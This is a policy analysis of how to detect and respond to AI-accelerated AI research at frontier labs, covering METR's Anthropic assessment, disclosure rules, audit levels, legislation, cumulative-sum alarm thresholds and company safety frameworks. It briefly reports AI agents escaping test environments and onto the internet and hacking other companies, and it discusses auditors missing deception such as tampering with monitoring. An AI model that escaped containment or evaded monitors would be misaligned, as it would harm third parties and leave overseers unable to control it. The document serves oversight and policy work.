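Cotra calls the November assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. The argument starts from the estimate that researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of researchers is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI must provide more and more help to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months of faster progress, researchers may need to work about 10 times as fast to maintain it.

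Cotra points out that the figure of 10 is close to the 12 from the Slack polls. The match is weak support, because METR put little weight on the polls and the 10 could easily be off by a factor of two. The match also depends on how much of the doubling came from AI. Suppose better algorithms account for two thirds of ordinary progress, and research depends equally on labor and computing power. If AI caused the entire doubling, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 2.5², or about 6. If AI's share is 80%, which makes its speedup 1.67, algorithmic progress must be twice as fast and the uplift is 4. If the overall factor is 1.3 instead of 2 and AI's share is still 80%, an uplift of 1.8 is enough. These uplifts don't include the adjustment for harder ideas.

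Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also considers this finding significant but doubts that results on tasks with clear answers carry over to more complex work. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, outsiders cannot tell how hard METR looked for each one or how close any might be.

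The result was higher than well-informed people had predicted, which gives the alarmed reading one advantage over mere extrapolation. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a sceptical explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. The 2024 acceleration in the public Epoch index was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change. Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in slope in late 2025, which is visible in public scores alone. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have reached the same stage later,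 when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, since large-scale reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. But Anthropic could have found ways to train reasoning models efficiently enough to avoid a surge in compute, and METR's public evidence does not rule that out.

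A further increase in Anthropic's pace would count against nostalgebraist's explanation, which allows for one speedup per company. A steady pace would not settle the dispute. It would resemble OpenAI's trend, which stayed roughly straight after its break, but on Cotra's argument it could also mean that growing help from AI was only offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Records of when Anthropic changed its training methods, and how much each change raised its scores, would be much more informative. METR saw nonpublic data on pretraining and reinforcement learning that might help.

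The evidence that Anthropic's progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for any particular size or cause of the acceleration. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1, and dprkay's version of the chart, with a jump at Mythos, still requires a faster trend afterward. The claim that AI caused most of the increase rests mainly on METR's judgment. Readers who trust METR have good reason to take that claim seriously, but the 80% figure is not a measurement.

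### Why the result may not apply to other companies

Anthropic's doubled pace does not imply that OpenAI or Google has doubled its own. Each company's acceleration factor compares its current pace with its own past pace, so two companies now progressing equally fast can have different factors. If both now gain 29 points a year, but one gained 15 a year in the baseline period and the other 22, their factors are 1.9 and 1.3. OpenAI sped up in 2024, during the period METR used as Anthropic's baseline, so using the same dates for OpenAI would give it a faster baseline.

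The effect of AI on research may also differ between companies. A company gains more from AI if its internal models are better at coding, its researchers have enough computing power to test the extra ideas, and its agents work with less supervision. Anthropic's models are especially strong at software, so the company could be an early case or an unusual one. METR's estimate of 1.4 with all developers included doesn't show whether the effect differs, because METR had internal data from only one company and the figure can be interpreted in two quite different ways.

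Other companies have let in outside assessors for other purposes. METR's spring pilot covered four companies but did not measure how fast any of them was progressing. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how well it monitors its AI agents. Comparing the companies' pace would require internal scores from each company on the same tests, every model dated the same way, and a baseline long enough to include each company's earlier speedups.

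## Which reporting rules make company figures more trustworthy?

Common reporting rules could help outsiders compare companies by limiting each company's choices about what to measure, when to publish and what to leave out. Many such rules would cost very little, but they work best together because a company that loses one choice can still use the others.

### What each rule would fix

| Rule | Distortion it removes | What it leaves |
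|---|---|---|
| Publish on fixed dates | Waiting for a good quarter or delaying bad news | The company still chooses what to measure |
| Name the measures beforehand | Picking the most flattering measure after seeing the results | The company can train its models for those measures |
| Report every test run | Publishing only the best of many scores | Informal trials that nobody records as tests |
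| Keep definitions unchanged | Jumps that come from a new method | Old measures that no longer fit the work |
| Include unreleased models | Public trends that lag behind internal progress | Models still in training |
| Give a reason for each gap | Silent omissions | Outsiders can't check the reason |
| Let an outsider do the calculation | Convenient baselines, break points and wording | The company still supplies the data |

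Even a bare count of test runs is useful. Readers can use it to estimate how much luck has inflated the best score and subtract that amount. A company can publish the count without revealing how it built the model.

When a company has to change a definition, it can publish one result under both the old and new methods. Suppose an automation index stood at 40 in June and a new method puts it at 55 in September, an apparent rise of 38%. If the old method gives 44 for September, the real rise was 10%, but readers can only know this if the company publishes both September figures.

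Naming the measures beforehand makes it easier to train models to score well on them. An outside tester can detect this with a secret set of equally hard tasks. If a model gains 12 points on the named test and 7 on the secret one, about 5 points of the gain probably come from tuning to the named test. The company must not see the secret tasks, even in its own logs, or it could train for them too.

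Fixed measures can also go out of date, and Toner and colleagues warn that a law might lock in old ones. To avoid this, the law could set only the duty to report and the reporting dates, and let an agency revise the list of measures on a regular schedule.

### Who should see the figures

Public figures are the easiest to check against other evidence, but they leave out what companies consider most sensitive. One option from the CSET workshop is two tiers of reporting, with detailed reports for the government and more general ones for the public. Toner and colleagues also see a risk in strict mandates. Companies already share information with agencies informally, and a legal duty to report could give company lawyers more say over what gets shared.

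Confidential reports are useful only if someone in government can interpret them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. IFP had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine confidential company reports into industry-wide figures on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subverting research, the division of computing power and the capital share of research spending. This would keep each company's figures private, but its main weakness is that it would also hide an outlier. If four companies have an acceleration factor of 1 and a fifth has a factor of 2, the average is 1.2, and the public does not learn that one company has doubled its pace. Governments could fix this by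 also publishing the highest factor without the company's name.

Totals also protect secrets poorly when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

Resident evaluators can see much more than any report contains. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. IFP proposes going further by placing CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could follow major research projects and the internal use of new models. If a law gave those staff a right to stay, a company could not end their access as it can a nonprofit's.

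### What rivals could learn

Anthropic's reasons for keeping some evidence private are that it could help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. IFP considers the commercial problem manageable. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand most general technical measures, and that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the sensitivity of those figures. It makes an exception for some details of new breakthroughs.

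IFP wants companies to publish the gap between their internal and public models, how they divide their computing power, and how much each source of progress contributes. But it would have the law require only risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Companies could therefore still be selective about disclosing the figures most relevant to a takeoff.

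A "comply or explain" rule would be a reasonable compromise. A company could withhold a figure, but it would have to say so on the fixed date and give a reason. The corporate governance code for British listed companies already works this way.

In its March 2025 advice on the US government's AI plan, METR recommended that the government measure more directly how far the leading American developers had automated research, and prepare to require reports on training runs and deployments above some scale. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) had supported a Commerce Department proposal for reports on large training runs and computing clusters. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind that proposal.

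Who must justify disclosing or withholding information matters as much as which measures are on the list. The forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* objects that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. A rule could instead let evaluators publish anything unless the company has given a specific reason to withhold it.

Companies can often report their pace with less risk to trade secrets by publishing a ratio, which reveals less than the numbers behind it. If a company says that it uses 2.5 times as much computing power for internal research as a year ago, rivals don't learn the amount or the methods, but they do learn that the company is investing heavily in automation, which could make them hurry. Delaying publication by three months would make the figure less useful to rivals, and the government could still receive it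 at once, so it would be warned just as early.

### How deep an audit should go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for audits. It defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor must take on trust. Its cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
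| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Cherry-picked test results; policies that staff do not follow | Hidden training runs; problems in areas nobody sampled |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
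| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 to be very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

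These levels were designed for claims about safety and security, but the same checks would work for claims about pace. Level 2 would add the most for now, because its auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and see records of how the company divides its computing power. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resembled level 2 in length and in the use of interviews, but METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

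The cost of audits is a weak objection for the largest companies. OpenAI's heaviest users of AI agents each use more than $7,000 of AI a day, so $1 million would cover about 143 days of one such researcher's use. The shortage of qualified auditors and the time company staff would spend answering their questions are more serious problems. Both are good reasons to start with the few companies at the frontier.

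Auditors also need to be independent. Brundage and colleagues would bar auditors from holding a financial stake in the companies they assess and would have audit firms avoid relying heavily on any one client. They would also require a cooling-off period for people who move between an audit firm and a company it audits. Anthropic likewise says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

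Payment is harder to get right. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor may hope that the company will hire it again. Brundage and colleagues called for ways to pay auditors that don't involve the audited company, and wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. One way would be to fund audits through a levy on all large developers and have an agency assign the auditors.

Donations avoid the problem of fees. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR still depends on companies for access, and they have given it free use of their models. A legal right to certain records would reduce this dependence more than extra money.

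Access also has to be secure. Auditors could read the most sensitive files on company premises or on monitored devices, and different auditors could see different parts. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements, in which a separate "clean team" studies confidential information and takes no part in decisions where knowing that information would create a conflict.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For a takeoff, regulators would first have to define "adverse", since a silent company could be hiding slow or fast progress. A rule could treat a missing figure as above the threshold, which would give a company below the threshold a reason to prove it.

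An audit of pace also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change. For example, an estimate of the acceleration factor could expire when the company starts using a much stronger model for its research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection. Auditors need settled standards to check a company against, and the science of how AI might escape human control does not have them yet. Cotra would therefore have companies publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can help develop the standards. This objection is strong against a private verdict that a model is "safe", but weaker against an audit of test scores, release dates or computing power, which auditors can check without settling what makes a model dangerous. Identifying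 the cause of an acceleration takes more judgment, so Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence applies there too.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries.

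SB 53 also has a version of the rule about gaps. A company that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

In a takeoff driven by better software, ever more capable models could fall below the limit of 10^26 operations as training becomes more efficient. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power than that to train. SB 53 also counts the computing power used in later stages such as reinforcement learning, so some of those models may still exceed the limit.

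New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. IFP points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies. In California, for example, a loss of control is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury.

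The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice gives them a recognized way to comply, and companies that sign it report to the EU's AI Office on each such model before selling it in Europe. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate models itself and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

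It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Toner and colleagues note that it may not if the company uses them outside the EU, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption also covers internal testing. This dispute may soon need to be resolved because, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from test environments.

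None of these laws requires a company to publish its acceleration factor or AI's share of its research.

### Bills before Congress

Several US bills would require more, but the provisions below are all proposals. The details of the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties come from IFP's description of the July version. The other information about that bill, and all the information about the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, comes from the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

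| Proposal | Disclosure and evaluation provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Public framework that covers decisions to use a model internally; confidential reports on risks from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours; federal evaluations | Introduced in July 2026 and since revised; not law on December 4 |
| MONITOR Act | Federal evaluations; government approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law on December 4 |
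| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft on December 4 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports on internal models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research | Introduced in June 2026; pending in August |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection for employees who report AI security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public | Introduced in May 2025; pending in August |

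Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act is the most directly relevant to a takeoff, but its wording may be too narrow. It covers a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability" to speed up AI research. At Anthropic, people still direct the work, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover even a doubling of its research pace, because its models were acting on instructions.

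Evaluators inside companies could fill more of the gaps in the public record than any written report could. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, companies would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years.

### What changes when a company is listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press. US securities law makes it riskier for a listed company to distort its statements. Investors can sue if the company deliberately or recklessly misleads them about an important fact, including by leaving out facts they need to understand what it did say. If the documents for the first share sale contain an important error, buyers don't have to prove intent. The same rule against fraud applies to private companies that sell shares, but a listed company has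 many more shareholders who could sue.

This may already have made disclosures more candid, since Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had once noticed an acceleration only after it happened.

However, a company can usually stay silent. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, meaning one that doesn't make any other statement misleading. A company that publishes a low estimate of its pace and hides its doubts therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that publishes no estimate. This could lead lawyers to recommend saying less.

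Listed companies also file regular reports with audited annual accounts. An accounting rule for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, will require them to show how much of their research spending goes to employee pay. If $2 billion of a company's $10 billion research spending is pay, computing power can account for at most 80% of the total. Outsiders will get a yearly upper limit on the capital share that doesn't depend on voluntary disclosure.

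Another rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, bars a company from giving important information to selected investors or analysts before it tells the public. If a company wants to tell a large shareholder that its research has sped up, it must generally tell everyone at the same time. The rule doesn't stop the company from briefing a government agency or an evaluator like METR in confidence.

All of these rules depend on what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its likely effect on the company. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion finds a 1% chance that its automated research will cause a disaster that destroys the company and kills millions of people. The expected loss to shareholders is $10 billion, or 1% of the company's value,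 and the share price might move that much on an ordinary day. That loss doesn't include the harm to everyone else, for whom the risk could be the most important fact about the company.

Materiality also depends on a company's size and business. A change in AI research that is material to Anthropic might not be to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. The loss of a large customer could be material to either company without being useful for monitoring a takeoff. Securities law can make published figures more reliable, but it was not designed to produce the figures that a takeoff monitor needs.

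### Checks on what companies report

Employees can reveal what reports leave out. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous acceleration might break no law. SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, though only if their job includes managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who notices that AI has taken over most of the experiments might not qualify.

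Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff another way to report false figures. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. An employee who knew that a published estimate of pace was false could report it this way if the error mattered to investors.

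Outsiders can also estimate some figures without a company's help. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the number of researchers, which sites such as LinkedIn partly reveal, and how the company divides its computing power. These estimates are rough, but they can expose a large omission. If chip deliveries and power contracts imply that a company has about 1 million chips, but it reports uses for only 600,000, someone should ask about the other 400,000. They may be in storage, waiting for electricity, or running a large project that the company has not disclosed.

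Such estimates are even more important for companies and countries that don't report at all. Reporting rules wouldn't slow American companies down much, even if Chinese companies kept their secrets. Critics who say the rules would put American companies at a disadvantage have a stronger case against a one-sided limit on research. The main danger of reporting is that rivals would learn from the reports, and confidential channels reduce that risk.

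Governments also need to learn more about those who don't report. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to collect more information about Chinese AI companies and to develop ways to monitor large computing clusters without the owner's cooperation. It also proposes building a fully verifiable data center, where engineers could test equipment for checking how chips are used. If that equipment works, countries could use it to confirm each other's reports without relying on trust.

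## When should a change in the indicators count as an alarm?

Even accurate, timely figures rise and fall for reasons unrelated to a takeoff, so a monitoring rule needs a cut-off for what counts as an alarm. A low cut-off lets random fluctuations set off false alarms, which people soon learn to ignore, while a high one may delay any response until a takeoff is well advanced.

It was hard to judge whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview should count as an alarm. Using the company's own capability index, Todd estimated that the model represented about six months of progress in two months, an acceleration factor of 3. In April there were good reasons to dismiss the jump as a one-off, but anyone who did lost seven months of warning before METR concluded in November that a speedup was probable.

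### Adding up small deviations

A standard tool for this problem is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. It adds up deviations that would mean little individually:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

Here x(t) is the newest observation, in standard deviations above the baseline average. Subtracting k each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Statisticians usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. Because S never falls below zero, a slow year cannot cancel out a later acceleration. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection.

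Suppose a capability index normally gains 4 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the pace doubles, the average gain rises to 8 points, a shift of one standard deviation, so k is 0.5. In this invented series, h is 4 and the pace doubles at the start of quarter 5.

| Quarter | Gain in points | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
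| 4 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 8 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 10 | 1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes two years after the pace doubled. In those two years the index gained 66 points, which would have taken more than four years at the old pace.

This delay is typical, since the test with these settings needs 8.4 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If each quarter were judged separately, keeping false alarms equally rare would require a cut-off 2.75 standard deviations above the baseline. A doubled pace would take about 25 quarters to produce a gain that large.

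Lowering h shortens the delay. These averages assume normally distributed, independent observations.

| h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 years | 25 months |
| 3 | 29 years | 19 months |
| 2 | 10 years | 13 months |
| 1 | 3 years | 8 months |

An h of 4 makes sense on a production line with many measurements a day. For quarterly data on AI it is far too cautious, since hardly anyone needs false alarms to be 84 years apart on average. An h of 2 would have raised the alarm in quarter 8 of the example, after one year. But the true false-alarm rate could differ a lot from the one in the table, because analysts have to estimate the baseline. With eight quarters of baseline data, their estimate of the standard deviation would typically be off by about 25%.

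### Getting the warning sooner

More frequent data help less than one might expect. A quarterly gain is the sum of three monthly gains, each noisier relative to its size. In the example, a doubled pace would shift the monthly gains by only 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 1 for the quarterly gains. A monthly test that gave false alarms just as rarely would still take about 25 months to detect the change.

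More precise data help much more. If evaluators halved the noise, for example by testing each model on more tasks, a doubled pace would be a shift of two standard deviations, and the test would detect it in about ten months even with h at 4. Larger accelerations also trigger the alarm sooner, so the long delays apply mainly to modest changes.

Watching indicators that change earlier can bring an alarm forward by more than any adjustment to the test can. If AI's share of research work rises nine months before the capability index speeds up, an alarm based on that share could come nine months earlier. But a higher share may never lead to faster progress, so the earlier alarm is also more likely to be false. It can justify a minor response, such as extra testing, long before a major one is justified.

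### Combining several indicators

Several weak signals can add up to strong evidence. An analyst can combine them with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each indicator. Each ratio must account for the indicators already included.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1:4) that a company's pace has doubled. Then three indicators jump in the same quarter. Two of them, the capability index and the time horizon, come from the company's tests of the same new model. The third, the computing power that AI agents use for research, comes from the company's accounts.

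Taken alone, the index and the time horizon each have a 60% chance of jumping if the pace has doubled and a 20% chance if it has not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. But a lucky test run or training on similar tasks would raise both. Once the index has jumped, the time horizon has a 90% chance of jumping too if the pace has doubled and a 75% chance if it has not, so the second jump adds a likelihood ratio of only 0.90/0.75 = 1.2.

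| Evidence | Ratio if treated as independent | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the capability index | 3 | 3 |
| Jump in the time horizon | 3 | 1.2 |
| Jump in computing power used by agents | 2 | 2 |
| All three together | 18 | 7.2 |
| Probability that the pace has doubled | 82% | 64% |

In practice, nobody has enough data to estimate the 1.2 well. A simple safeguard is to group indicators by source and count only the strongest one in each group. That gives a combined ratio of 6 and a probability of 60%, which is close to the correct answer. Analysts should also write down their ratios before the figures arrive, because a jump can easily seem more telling once it has happened.

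### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

There are two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. One is a model that could replace the company's entire research staff. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions.

| Words of the policy | What they require |
|---|---|
| "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | A factor of 2, which the company may measure or forecast |
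| "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" | Twice the pace of each baseline, the second covering at least three model generations |
| "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D" | Baselines without much help from AI |
| "it is plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" | AI as a plausible major cause, as opposed to hiring, computing power or general productivity |
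| "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | A trend that points to a further speedup |

AI can double the pace of progress compared with what it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, and AI only restores the old pace. Anthropic states that this would not cross the threshold, because such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable for detecting a takeoff, but the threshold would give no warning that a company in this position depends heavily on AI for its research.

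The wording does not specify how confident the company must be. METR's main estimate of 1.9 and the interval around it imply roughly a 40% chance that the trend had at least doubled. A rule that required a 25% chance of doubling would have triggered an alarm, but a rule that required 95% confidence or a best estimate of at least 2 would not.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, a more concrete test for the replacement route, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its researchers. An unreleased system known as Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The test leaves out tasks that Mythos Preview does reliably, which lowers that model's score and probably exaggerates Model 2's lead over it.

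### Did Anthropic cross it in July?

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2, but METR found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that in November Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic determined that same month that it had met the threshold, so the remaining dispute is mostly about when the threshold was crossed.

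The August figures, such as the 1.97 that METR calculated, were too close to 2 to settle whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic also may not have met the last condition, even in November. If nostalgebraist is right that each company speeds up once, when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, the pace could double and then not accelerate further.

How much the delay mattered depends on the threshold's purpose. According to Mowshowitz, the August report describes the threshold as "a potential early warning". The danger Anthropic has in mind is much faster progress, equivalent to between a thousandfold and a ten-billionfold increase in effective computing power within a year. Measured against the ninefold yearly growth in the policy's example, those increases correspond to acceleration factors of 3.1 and 10.5.

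By that standard, a factor of 2 is early. However, Anthropic planned to complete its main precautions by the time its models reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz judged in August that it was not close to completing all of them. An alarm at that threshold therefore comes too late to start the preparations. Anthropic had so little to lose from starting a few months early that it should have treated the threshold as crossed in August. The remedy, which its policy already suggests, is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses.

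Crossing the threshold requires an outside review if the published risk report omits information that readers would need to judge the conclusions, but it does not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in two narrower cases. If it has a clear lead, with no competitor about to build a similar model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there are such competitors and strong evidence that all of them can make that argument themselves, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

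### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also have thresholds for automated research.

| Company and level | Threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
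| OpenAI, Critical | An AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security and a safety case, including for large-scale internal use |
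| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

OpenAI's Critical level triggers the strongest response but may come very late. One test for it requires progress to continue at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and three months at that rate equals 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The other test, an agent better than human research scientists, could give an earlier warning if OpenAI had a reliable way to measure it.

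A much smaller change could trigger Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but "substantially" is not defined numerically, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a factor of 1.5 meets it. Anthropic's factor of 2 is easier to check, and the company can act on a forecast. Combining the three would be better than using any one alone, with a modest numerical threshold for outside review and a higher one for stopping development.

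### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worthwhile when the expected cost of doing nothing exceeds the expected cost of acting needlessly. If missing a real acceleration would cost R times as much as a needless response, the break-even probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + R)

The costs below are invented.

| Response | R | Respond when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Closer measurement | 19 | 5% |
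| Outside review | 4 | 20% |
| Delay | 0.5 | 67% |

With these values, the three jumps in the earlier example would justify an outside review but not a delay. An analyst who treated them as independent would get 82% and order the delay too. People who expect a takeoff to be catastrophic would put R for a delay far above 0.5 and accept many needless delays to avoid missing a necessary one. Much of the disagreement over thresholds is about how harmful a missed alarm would be compared with a false one.

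Doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold can trigger a mild response. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming increasingly hard to rule out the possibility that a model had reached an earlier version of its threshold. Most tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains. With so small a sample, as many as 17% of similar employees might have disagreed even if all 16 had said that the model fell short. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

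Withholding a model from the public is a poor response to faster research, because a model speeds up research through internal use, which the company can continue. Anthropic decided not to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Trying Model 2 first in a few parts of the company with better controls was a more relevant precaution.

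In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, so a 90-day wait could leave time for an outside review of the new model. But it would add only one observation to a quarterly series, which isn't enough to show whether the pace of progress has changed.

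The law would also have to define "much stronger". Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench it was 8 points ahead of Mythos Preview. A definition based on general capability might therefore exempt it from the wait, even if it was unusually useful for research. A definition based on research tasks would fit the purpose better.

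### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, whom Brinsa identifies as co-founder Sam McCandlish, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Both bodies must approve the report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks. The Trust may also request an outside review, but had not done so for the August report.

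This leaves the main decision with people whose company would bear the commercial cost of a delay. An outside evaluator has less reason to avoid an alarm but no power to enforce a response. Amodei's proposal would let the government block risky training, though officials would need people who understand the evidence. Responses that cause little disruption could be automatic, while outside evaluators judge the evidence and a regulator decides on any long delay.

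### A sample rule

This rule is for a single company. Its numbers are illustrative, and S is the cumulative sum with k at 0.5.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicators | A: gain in a capability index that includes unreleased models. B: gain on a secret set of AI research tasks. C: growth in the computing power that AI agents use for research. |
| Sources | A: the company's test records, which an outside evaluator checks. B: tests that the evaluator runs. C: company accounts, which an auditor checks. All three arrive every quarter on a fixed date. |
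| Baseline | The average and standard deviation over eight quarters before AI did much of the research. The evaluator publishes the dates beforehand. |
| Cut-off 1 | S exceeds 2 for any indicator. |
| Response 1 | Within 30 days, the company starts monthly tests and records how researchers spend their time. This is automatic. |
| Cut-off 2 | S exceeds 4 for A or B, or exceeds 2 both for C and for either A or B. |
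| Response 2 | Outside reviewers get high access, finish within 90 days and publish a summary. This is also automatic. |
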